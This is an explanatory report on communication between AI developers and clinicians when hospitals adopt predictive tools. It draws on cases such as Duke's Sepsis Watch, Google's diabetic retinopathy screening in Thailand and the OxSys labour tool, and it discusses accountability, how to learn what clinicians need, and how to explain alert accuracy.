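# Communication between developers and clinicians when an AI tool is introduced, and what it does for accountability

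## Who talks to whom, and what accountability requires

Hospitals and clinics use AI tools to estimate which inpatients are likely to get worse, mark suspicious areas on scans and sort patients by urgency. Developers seldom work at the bedside and clinicians seldom help build the tools, so the two groups have to talk. Developers can tell clinicians what a tool does and where it fails. Clinicians can tell developers what they need, what goes wrong in practice and what should change. Some of the people involved expect this communication to win clinicians' trust and make developers answerable for what they built, as well as improve the tool.

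### Bought tools and home-built tools

Three parties communicate when an AI tool is introduced. The developer builds and maintains the tool. The deploying organisation is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts it into use, which in practice means the managers, IT staff and committees who decide whether to adopt it, on which wards and with what training. The end user is the nurse, doctor or other clinician who works with its output. It matters a good deal whether the developer is an outside company or an in-house team.

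Many American hospitals use both predictive AI tools from outside companies and tools they built themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of hospitals. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had tools from the vendor of their electronic health record (the software that holds patients' charts), 52% had tools from other companies and 50% had built their own.

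The users and developers of a purchased AI tool have different employers, linked by a contract. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. They said that vendors did not always give hospitals a clear way to monitor the product, and that hospitals were sometimes so slow to approve data sharing that the vendor had little information about how its product was performing. The radiologists also raised the issue of payment, since a department may do a lot of work to gather performance data for the vendor. Most of their AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use, so these are early impressions.

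The hospital stands between the developer and the clinicians, but it often cannot judge what it passes along. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, argue that buyers lack basic information about how a model was developed and how it performs elsewhere. They add that outside the largest research and teaching systems, hospitals lack the specialists to build such tools or evaluate what vendors offer. If the vendor also controls the updates, training data, monitoring and interface, the hospital has little room to inspect or adapt the tool, as *When is AI “just another innovation”?* points out. The hospital can still negotiate the contract. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that vendors are keen enough to sell that hospitals can bargain over liability and over disclaimers that would shift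 it onto them.

In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a tool their team built in-house to spot sepsis (a severe infection that can lead to organ failure) in the emergency department of Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Nurses could talk to the developers directly. The developers kept a 55-inch monitor in their office showing the live application, and their motto was "we built it, we own it". They still had to qualify as a supplier to their own hospital, which included load tests and security reviews. To connect the tool, they also spent six months on weekly calls with the IT department and the outside company that supplied the record system.

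A shared employer brings developers and clinicians closer, but it also means that the developers' colleagues would have to judge them. A team can also be in-house for one hospital and a vendor for another. Duke licensed its sepsis model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. DIHI (2026), the Duke institute where much of the Sepsis Watch team worked, reports that Duke is licensing a newer platform, Scout, to other health systems.

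Of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance*, 16 said that the institution behind an AI system affects their trust in it, with a preference for universities and hospitals over companies. It is harder to tell whether tools built by hospitals deserve this preference. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test models locally, but so were hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in larger systems, so money and staff may explain the local testing as much as in-house development does.

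Hospitals introduce AI tools in steps, whoever built them. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, sets out five: defining the problem, testing the model on past records, a silent trial, a pilot, and a large trial or general rollout. During the silent trial, or silent period, the tool runs on live patient data but its output does not guide care. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) includes the choice to buy, build or find a partner in the first step of its lifecycle. The rollout itself is the period from preparing users for the tool to its routine use.

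### The case for doing without explanations

Sendak and colleagues argue that clinicians can trust a model, and its makers can answer for it, even if the model is not interpretable, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Many experts hold that both require interpretability. Sepsis Watch runs on a deep-learning model that scores patients every hour and gives no reasons. A nurse watches the scores and phones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient, and the physician decides whether to treat. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores to either of them, and argues that it built trust and accountability by other means.

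They define trust as an individual's belief that the system is appropriate and accurate, and accountability as "the ways in which technologists and designers can be held responsible" for the system's performance. They set aside the accountability of individual clinicians, which has its own long legal history. Under these definitions, a person can firmly trust a system that is inappropriate or inaccurate, and it is unclear who would hold technologists and designers responsible.

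"The Human Body Is a Black Box" raises several doubts about explaining models to clinicians. Questioning an explanation takes technical training, and doctors may not want to turn their attention from patients to software. Clinicians also routinely rely on information whose origins they do not fully understand. A doctor who orders a blood test knows how often it misses disease or raises a false alarm, but often has little idea how the laboratory gets the result. Medicine cannot always supply causes either, which is the point of the team member's remark that gave the paper its title. Experts disagree about what counts as sepsis and only partly understand why it develops. There is also no consensus on what an explanation of a model should consist of.

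The comparison with blood tests is the most persuasive part of this argument. Doctors can ignore the chemistry because somebody else checks it, so the argument needs a similar check on AI. In the United States, as Kim and colleagues note, a laboratory without federal certification cannot collect payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes. They saw no established system of that kind for AI in health care in 2023. Sendak and colleagues concede this and conclude that hospitals have to build trust and accountability locally, which means that local practices have to do the job that certification does for laboratories.

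Clinicians elsewhere still ask for reasons. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one English NHS trust. A senior doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it. Sendak and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that the model's output could go unexplained but the clinical decision could not, and that people did the work of getting from the output to a decision they could explain. Although nobody had planned it, nurses began reading the patient's chart before they phoned the physician so that they could give a full clinical picture.

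They propose four practices in place of an interpretable model. Developers should define the problem in context, starting with what front-line clinicians see going wrong in their particular hospital. They should build relationships early and often with everyone whose work the tool affects, on the view that trust in a technology comes from relationships rather than from its specification. (Duke created a full-time post for this.) They should respect professional discretion, so that the tool prompts a clinician to look and the physician makes the diagnosis. And they should maintain feedback loops, so that users' reports reach people who can change the tool and users learn what came of them. At Duke, the team used meetings as much to collect problems as to give out information, and it launched a second version of the interface two months into the pilot because of what it heard there.

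All this evidence comes from one case, and mostly from people who built the tool, though an independently funded anthropologist added 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation. Clinicians did work with the tool without explanations, but nobody ran Sepsis Watch with explanations, or without the four practices, for comparison. It is therefore unclear which of the practices, if any, contributed to this.

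### Being heard and holding someone to account

Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability much more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Consequences only have to be possible, and that possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

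Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward gets an alert that a patient is at high risk of sepsis. The patient had a hip replaced that morning, and the fast pulse and high white-cell count come from the operation. The nurse clicks "false alert" and adds a note saying so. The developer's support desk replies with thanks the same day, and the next version of the tool allows for recent surgery. This is a good result, but it depended on the developer choosing to listen. If no one had read the message, nothing would have followed. Even with the reply, no one had to explain why the tool went live on a surgical ward without being tested on surgical patients.

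Now suppose the report goes to a hospital committee, and the contract obliges the developer to answer the committee's questions. The committee asks how often the tool gives false alerts after surgery and whether the developer knew. It can judge the answer inadequate, and can switch off the alerts on that ward or withhold a payment. The developer is now accountable, even if the committee accepts the explanation and changes nothing, and the nurse hears nothing more.

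The committee also needs standards to judge by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework that applies Bovens's definition to software built on language models, requires five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining and the implications that follow. A single false alert would not breach any sensible standard, because some false alerts are expected. At the threshold the Duke team chose, the model's positive predictive value (the share of its positive alerts that turn out to be right) was 20%, so the team expected about four in five high-risk alerts to be wrong. A committee that has agreed on such a figure beforehand can hold a developer to it, instead of having only a nurse's complaint and a developer's reassurance to go on.

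Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, responsiveness and participation. Transparency gives a forum material to work with, but does not guarantee that anyone will scrutinise it. Consultation informs a decision before it is made, while accounting for the decision comes afterwards. On this view, the four practices are mostly consultation, because clinicians help to frame the problem, get to know the developers and ask for changes, but the developers decide. The Duke team also took steps that are not among the four practices and come much closer to a forum. It registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, talked candidly about turning the tool off if it missed them, and set up an external board to oversee safety, although the chief nursing officer sat on it.

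The monthly governance committee, which Sendak and colleagues count as a feedback loop, is a borderline case of accountability. Hospital leaders who could change the workflow met there to review individual treatment failures. Bovens accepts informal consequences, so having to explain a bad month to the heads of the emergency department might be enough.

Some of the confusion arises because “accountability” has two meanings. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. “We built it, we own it” expresses the virtue. A developer who told Nouis and colleagues that a feedback loop “helps trace accountability” was closer to the mechanism, but a forum still has to use the record of who questioned which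 suggestion as evidence.

Bovens had ministers and European agencies in mind when he defined accountability, but later writers have applied his definition to algorithms with little difficulty and have considered who else should have a say. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, should be members of the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum. By either standard, a committee made up only of hospital managers seems too narrow.

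It can also be hard to know whom to hold to account, which Bovens describes as the problem of many hands. In the invented case, the developer chose the training data, the hospital chose the ward and the physician decided on treatment. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* similarly assigns intended use, validation and updates to the vendor; local configuration, training and monitoring to the institution; and the final decision to the clinician. These divisions quickly become unclear. Some of the AI experts in *Bridging perspectives* thought that responsibility could shift back to developers who had not trained clinicians clearly in what the tool was for. Of the 40 people Nouis and colleagues spoke to, 28 thought clinicians should bear responsibility for outcomes and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both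 views.

The forum can have the same problem. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI named more than one internal body as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. When there are four, each can reasonably assume that another is questioning the developer.

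## Finding out what clinicians need before the tool is built or bought

Developers have to learn from clinicians how they work before they can explain a tool to them. Sendak and colleagues put this first among their four practices, as "define the problem in context", but that phrase doesn't specify how to do it. Most teams watch clinicians work, interview them, show them a prototype or ask what went wrong with an earlier tool, and each method reveals things that the others miss.

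### Ways of learning what the work is like

Observing clinicians at work is a good way to find the steps that nobody writes down. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in Thailand who screened people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Without AI, the nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, usually somewhere else. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist replied a week or two later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually had an answer within days. These nurses were already sorting patients by urgency, and any new tool would have to fit around that practice or replace it.

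Watching takes a lot of time, though, and an observer sees only the work as it is now. People's hopes and grievances mostly come out in interviews. Several of the Thai nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings of the images, and they looked forward to using the AI's results as proof. "They don't believe us," one said. But in interviews people describe their work from memory, and if the tool does not exist yet, they have to guess how they would use it.

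A prototype reduces guesswork about what clinicians need. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried three versions of a chest X-ray tool with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. The first was a set of mock-up screens, and the later two ran a working model on real, anonymised X-rays. The radiologists chose a case from the worklist, read it without AI, read it again with AI and then adjusted the settings.

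In one case the AI had correctly found three problems, including a life-threatening one, air around a collapsed lung. A senior radiologist pointed out that the case might not be urgent, because the lung was already improving under treatment. The prototype had no access to the patient's history, so it could not distinguish an old problem from a new one. The sessions also produced an idea that was not in the prototype, a tool that would read the radiologist's finished report and alert the radiologist only if something was missing.

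Prototypes have limits too. These sessions lasted about an hour on average and no patient's treatment depended on them, so they provide little evidence of how well the tool would work on a busy day. Some needs surface only in use, as the Duke team found during its pilot. A prototype also leads people to discuss what is on the screen rather than whether anyone needs it.

Asking clinicians about AI tools they have already used takes little effort, and it can expose failures that developers would count as successes. Radiologists who had piloted other AI systems complained to Zając's team that the systems kept flagging obvious findings. The findings were often correct, but experienced radiologists spent time checking each one and learned nothing from it. Clinicians can blame a tool for a staffing or training problem, so it helps to compare their account with what an observer sees.

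Developers should also ask what users would have to provide for the tool to work. In *Perceived Potential and Challenges of Supporting Coronary Artery Disease Treatment Decisions* (2026), an industry partner suggested finding out which data are easy to get and which would take doctors extra steps, since extra work can prevent adoption.

### How early developers ask

Developers often consult clinicians late. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 articles that reported clinicians' views of AI tools. Twenty-four were what they call design studies, in which the designers of a working tool described it and reported feedback from users. In 19 of these, the designers consulted clinicians mainly at later stages, and in the other 5 they did so throughout.

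A more detailed count in the same review is slightly less discouraging. Twelve teams reported feedback only after finishing the design, seven consulted users at least twice, and five did so three or more times. Nine teams consulted users before designing anything, so at least four of the 19 "later" teams had also done so.

The review may overstate or understate how often developers ask clinicians what they need. It excluded articles that reported no feedback from clinicians, so developers as a whole probably ask less often than those in the review. But articles also leave out details, and Tulk Jesso and colleagues could not tell how many design teams had clinicians as members.

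They use the phrase "worthy nails" for a common result of asking clinicians late what they need. Developers have a method and a dataset (the hammer), and they choose an important medical problem (the nail) to use them on without finding out whether clinicians need help with it. If developers consult clinicians only at the end, they can still improve the display, but it is too late to choose a different problem.

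A newer review suggests that this has not changed much. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) covered 37 studies, with searches up to February 2026. Most projects involved clinicians only in particular phases, usually design or evaluation, rather than throughout. None of the studies gave systematic evidence from a tool in routine care.

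The newer review gives more detail about what clinicians influenced. In six studies they helped identify the variables for training the model, and in many more they helped shape its explanations and displays. Developers still made most of the decisions about the model itself. The two reviews are not a reliable before-and-after comparison, because the newer one goes back to 2012, uses different criteria and includes some of the same work. It also counts fairly light consultation as involvement, including kinds that may have changed nothing.

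### OxSys: interviews before launch

OxSys, the Oxford System, is a tool for deciding when to intervene in labour. It combines a mother's risk factors with cardiotocography (CTG), the standard recording of the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions, and its developers drew on data from 60,000 births. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024), Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys while it was still in development. None of them used the tool in the study. The interviewer first asked how they made decisions and what was wrong with existing monitors, and only then described OxSys. This order was sensible because hearing about the tool first could have influenced how they described their work.

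The clinicians predictably wanted accurate and fast risk assessments, but their other answers were more useful. One obstetrician explained that staff interpret the CTG first and look at the other risk factors afterwards, and would prefer a single score that combined them. Clinicians also wanted to inspect the evidence themselves, including which women the developers had tested the tool on and how often it was wrong. They mostly did not care whether a company or a university had built it, whereas most of the radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* did. Developers should therefore be cautious about relying on interviews with clinicians from another specialty.

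The interviews also point to a conflict that developers could miss if clinicians asked only for "accuracy". OxSys is meant to reduce unnecessary interventions as well as catch babies in danger. But the obstetricians described their specialty as very averse to risk, partly because of lawsuits, and one said, "I don't want low risk, I want none." Some of them may find it hard to follow a tool that advises waiting, even if it is usually right.

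The researchers took the findings to a workshop with the developers and the project's patient and public involvement team. They discussed how to show that OxSys was more accurate than current practice, whether it should prompt staff to consider particular risk factors, and whether to call it "decision support" instead of "AI". They also discussed a round-the-clock call centre and a training budget. Dlugatch and colleagues do not mention any of the interviewed clinicians attending, so the researchers seem to have spoken for them. The study brought clinicians' concerns to the developers before launch, but its effect on the tool is unclear because the paper does not report which ideas the developers adopted.

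### Eye screening in Thailand: problems that accuracy had hidden

Thailand needed faster eye screening. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country aimed to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million patients with diabetes each year, but had only about 200 retinal specialists. Google's system could identify signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. Beede's team studied its use in 11 clinics over eight months, alongside a trial of its performance.

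The system rejected many of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain quality, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Zając and colleagues put the share of ungradable cases at 21%. Under the original rules, each of those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they could see no sign of disease, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. Every image also had to be uploaded, and slow connections held up the queue. One nurse said patients had waited since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

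None of this contradicts the laboratory result, because an accuracy figure covers only the images that a system grades. Much of the trouble came from images the system did not grade and from the time it took to send images.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the researchers responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the failures on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and argues that nurses and patients could have prevented them. That seems fair as a criticism of the timing. The team deserves credit for doing its fieldwork before any wide release, but Google had already trained the model, and by then the referral rule was easier to change than the model. A few hundred ordinary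 photographs from Thai clinics, collected before training, would probably have exposed the image problem.

A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that a deep-learning system performed about as well as retina specialists. The system's positive predictive value was 79%, compared with 76% for the specialists. Anyone introducing such a system on a large scale still has to consider workflows and local conditions, according to the study.

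### Whom to ask

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, has a rule: "Ask nurses first, doctors second." If they disagree, he says he would believe the nurse, because nurses know what is happening. He told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*, 2026) that he had at first staffed his own data-science team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected.

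Like Shah, many developers start with doctors. Of the 24 design studies in the 2022 review, 15 were about tools for physicians and 4 about tools for nurses. Even *Bridging perspectives*, a study of cooperation between AI experts and healthcare professionals, recruited no healthcare professionals other than doctors with experience of AI. According to Rambach and colleagues, nurses notice small changes in behaviour and everyday functioning that electronic records capture poorly, so a model trained on those records may lack the information too. Developers may not find out what is missing unless they ask a nurse.

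Shah's rule is too simple to work as a tie-breaker. A nurse knows more about who answers an alert at 3 a.m., but a radiologist knows more about which shadows on an X-ray are hard to read. It makes more sense to start with the people who will handle the tool's output and those who will get extra work from it, who in hospitals are often nurses.

People in the same profession can also want opposite things. In Zając's study, junior radiologists spent much longer on each X-ray than senior radiologists, and one liked "getting almost overwhelmed by data" and sorting it out afterwards. The senior radiologists, who took a minute or two, wanted help only with subtle findings. Managers had other priorities. A radiologist at a large private hospital in Kenya expected its administration to want every small thing flagged, for fear of lawsuits, and thought this would irritate some radiologists. A vendor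 that asks only the managers who sign the contract will learn only what managers want.

Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, lets anyone on its staff propose an AI tool. A wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts which patients are likely to develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, the system's chief digital transformation officer, says many staff use it, partly because the nurse is enthusiastically training her colleagues. The idea came from someone who treats the condition, which avoids the problem of building a tool first and then looking for a use for it. But Freeman is describing his own programme and gives no figures, and an open call will mostly attract people who already like the idea of AI.

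Most ways of recruiting participants risk reaching only enthusiasts. Zając's team recruited participants through email and professional networks and did not pay them. The OxSys researchers used cold contacts, social media, referrals and people they knew, and most interviews took place during breaks at work. Someone with no interest in AI is unlikely to give up a break to discuss it. Paid or protected time should help, but Rambach and colleagues found it in only five of their 37 studies.

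Tulk Jesso and colleagues found in their own research that people had less chance to be heard in large meetings, particularly when supervisors attended. One team in the newer review ran separate walkthroughs for doctors and nurses for this reason.

Sceptical clinicians are worth consulting because they may already have found the problem. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and alerted staff to changes, on a bone-marrow transplant ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, had asked for a formal discussion beforehand. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to alerts. By her account, managers had few clear answers and treated the questions as resistance to technology. They said the device could help to detect bleeding in the brain early, but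 she pointed out that it did not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped BioButton after about a year, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses' questions would have been a good start to a list for the vendor.

### What a buyer can still change

When a hospital buys a finished product, the developer has already made most of the design decisions. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, most participants reported few chances to help design the tools they used, although one met regularly with a vendor's developers.

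The buyer may still control some settings. Zając and colleagues identify four things that a radiology tool should let each site adjust: the job it does, the findings it looks for, the threshold at which it reports them and how it explains them. The right choice depends on the site. A Kenyan radiologist said that sorting cases by urgency would be valuable with 100 X-rays waiting and fairly pointless with five. A second check was more useful at a small Danish imaging clinic, where the worry was that nobody would look again for a missed tumour until the patient came back, perhaps two years later.

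Settings only select from what the model can already do. A hospital may be able to switch off a finding that its radiologists consider obvious, but it cannot add one that the developers never trained the model to detect. It also cannot get the tool to recognise that a problem is old if the tool never receives the patient's earlier scans. Lowering the threshold will catch more disease and cause more false alarms, but it will not make the model better at telling the two apart.

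For a buyer, early interviews and observation mainly help in choosing between products and deciding what to ask for in the contract. The hospital can ask which settings it will control, whether the vendor trained the model on images like its own, and what happens to cases that the tool rejects. It should also ask about price. One of the Kenyan radiologists wondered whether cost would force the hospital to choose which images to run through the AI, and Zając and colleagues point out that running every image may be too expensive for rural hospitals that are short of radiologists and need the tool most.

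The hospital can also make changes of its own, such as improving the lighting or the internet connection, or having someone check rejected images before a patient has to travel. If the staff's questions still have no good answers, it can decide not to buy the tool.

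## Telling clinicians what the tool can and cannot do before launch

Once a hospital has settled on a tool, the developers and managers know things about it that the ward staff do not. The staff need some of this before the first alert arrives:

- what the tool is for
- which patients it covers
- where it fails, as far as anyone knows
- how many alerts to expect, and how many of them will be wrong
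- what to do when one comes
- when to stop using the tool

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described to Scientific American what can happen when staff are unclear about what to do with an alert. A sepsis flag came up for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear the fluid, and it might have ended up in her lungs. When he warned about this, the charge nurse told him to do it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The alert may well have been right about sepsis, but it took no account of what fluids would do to this patient. (The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede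 it.)

### Duke's one-page sheet

Duke answers most of these questions on a single page called "Model Facts". Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) explain how it came about in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. A Duke team had built a model that estimated, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team intended it to prompt early conversations about palliative care and the goals of care. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

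The question seemed harmless, but it reminded the team of a model that Microsoft researchers had described in 2015. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The asthma patients in the records had died less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide who could manage with less treatment would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. The fact sheet for Duke's mortality model, published in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, therefore warns against using it to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's care. Duke went on to make such sheets for its other machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

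The sheet for the sepsis model is laid out like a drug label, with a summary, performance figures, directions and warnings. It does not cover everything a nurse needs. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), which describes the launch, contains some of the missing information.

| What users need to know | Duke's answer for Sepsis Watch | On the sheet? |
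|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Picks out patients for further assessment; does not diagnose | Yes |
| Patients covered | Adults in the emergency department; not intensive care | Yes |
| Known limits | Looks for the first episode of sepsis in a stay; gives no reasons for a score | Yes |
| Expected alerts | About 7 high-risk patients a day | No |
| What to do | The nurse phones the emergency physician, who decides | Only that clinicians should weigh the score with other information |
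| When to stop | Staff raise concerns, or performance deteriorates | Yes |

Keeping the phone call off the sheet is sensible because a hospital may change its workflow more often than its model. Duke covered the workflow in training instead. Nurses practised on a test version with made-up patients and got a one-page handout. The tablet they carried also had a list of phone numbers and a map of the emergency department. A hospital that copies only the sheet will miss the training and these other materials.

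The line about when to stop is the most unusual part. Staff concerns about how people are using the model are enough reason to stop, so nurses do not have to prove that its performance has got worse. But the line gives no threshold for a fall in performance and no contact, so a nurse who thought it was time to stop would first have to find out who could stop it. Adding one line with these details would fix this.

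Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own version of the sheet, with local performance figures, and to update it when the model changes. Duke's launch of Sepsis Watch shows why. The first live version left out one of the two main components of the model the team had validated, because the tool was easier to run without it. Sendak and colleagues report that this made little difference to performance, but the published accuracy figures are for a slightly different model from the one the nurses were using.

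### "0.94" and "four in five will be wrong"

The version of the sheet in "The Human Body Is a Black Box" gives the model's AUROC as 0.882 on older records and 0.943 on emergency visits from 2018. Another version also includes the positive predictive value. AUROC, or AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for a model that scores patients at random and 1 for a perfect model.

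Nurses never have to choose between two such patients. They have one patient and one alert, and they want to know how likely the alert is to be right. The AUROC cannot tell them, but Duke's other figures can give a rough idea. On an average day, about seven patients reached the high-risk level, at which the positive predictive value was 20%:

7 × 0.20 = 1.4 right, and 7 × 0.80 = 5.6 wrong

So a nurse could expect one or two of the day's alerts to be right and five or six to be wrong. Over a week, that is about 10 right and 39 wrong.

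This is only an illustration, because Duke's 20% may not be a count of patients. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, validated the model in 12-hour blocks. Suppose a patient scores high in two consecutive blocks and develops sepsis right after the second. That counts as one false alert and one correct one, although the nurse who phoned about the patient was right to worry all along. If Duke calculated the 20% this way, the share of patients for whom the alert was right could be higher than 20%.

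A nurse who hears "0.94" will probably take it to mean that the tool is right 94% of the time. After four false alerts in a row, they are likely to decide that the tool is broken, and the physicians they phoned may decide that the nurse is unreliable. A nurse who has heard that four in five alerts will be wrong knows that such a run is normal. If each alert has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others, four in a row will all be wrong about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Twenty in a row will all be wrong only about 1% of the time, so a nurse who sees that has good reason to report it.

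Telling people that four in five alerts will be wrong could also put them off a useful tool, so the figure needs context. About 6.4% of the emergency visits in the 2018 data involved sepsis, so a patient with an alert is roughly three times as likely as the average patient to develop it. Checking a false alert takes a look at the chart and a phone call, while missing sepsis can be fatal. Nurses also need to be told that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. In one test by Bedoya and colleagues, with the model limited to three alarms an hour, it caught 10.5 of the 17.9 daily cases early and missed the other 7.4.

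Duke had reason to be careful about false alerts because an earlier warning system there had fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. This tendency to ignore alerts after too many wrong or useless ones is called alert fatigue.

A higher AUROC does not even mean that a nurse will see fewer false alerts. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that theirs rose to 0.943 because the 2018 data included many low-risk patients who went home from the emergency department. Sepsis was also much rarer in that group, at 6.4% compared with 19% of the admitted patients in the older data, and rarity makes alerts less reliable. Take an invented tool that catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

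| Per 1,000 patients | 19% have sepsis | 6.4% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 114 | 38 |
| False alerts | 41 | 47 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 74% | 45% |

The tool distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't equally well in both columns, but most of its alerts in the second column are wrong. For the same reason, a vendor's figures from another hospital may not hold on a ward where the disease is less common.

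### What clinicians ask for and what developers offer

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands what users should know about a tool. The clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data, so they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out. One pointed out that it is easy to forget in daily practice that a tool does not apply in pregnancy, for example.

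The clinicians also preferred performance to be described in terms of false positives and false negatives rather than AUC. One clinician could work out what measures like AUC meant each time but could not say whether a given value was good. Another objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 might still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

In November the team published a second analysis of the same interviews, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output and how much weight to give it, while the experts concentrated on performance metrics and technical settings. One expert suspected that most doctors think an AUC applies equally to all their patients, although a model may predict well for some groups and badly for others.

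The two groups were closer than this gap suggests. Both wanted users to know about the training population and the tool's limits, and several experts criticised their own field for chasing a high AUC. The experts also admitted that the warnings in such documents are often too vague. One explained that a developer without much clinical background finds it hard to judge which limitations are critical, so developers should write the warnings together with clinicians.

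The two groups disagreed more about what to do when someone uses a tool outside its limits. Some experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients it was not designed for. Clinicians were divided, and some thought they should decide this for themselves. One clinician said they would enter an age of 70 for a fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. This makes clinical sense, but the model was trained on patients' real ages, so nobody knows whether its prediction would be accurate for such a patient. A developer who hears about this practice before launch can test it or warn against it.

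Mingels and colleagues showed all participants three ways of documenting the same model. They liked the first page of a Model Facts sheet best, but it omitted the size of the training data and the list of excluded patients. They least liked the Model Card, a similar document meant mainly for developers. One clinician would use Model Facts in the clinic and a longer reporting checklist for background, which seems a sensible division.

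These are the views of a few people who were probably keener on AI than most. Only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part, all from academic or specialist centres. The specialties listed are medical, such as oncology and cardiology, and do not include nursing. Nurses may well want something different. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, nurses and physicians in children's intensive care wanted different information depending on their role and their knowledge of predictive models.

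For *Hello AI* (2019), a Google team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers strictly or leniently. They compared this with what they know about the colleagues they ask for second opinions.

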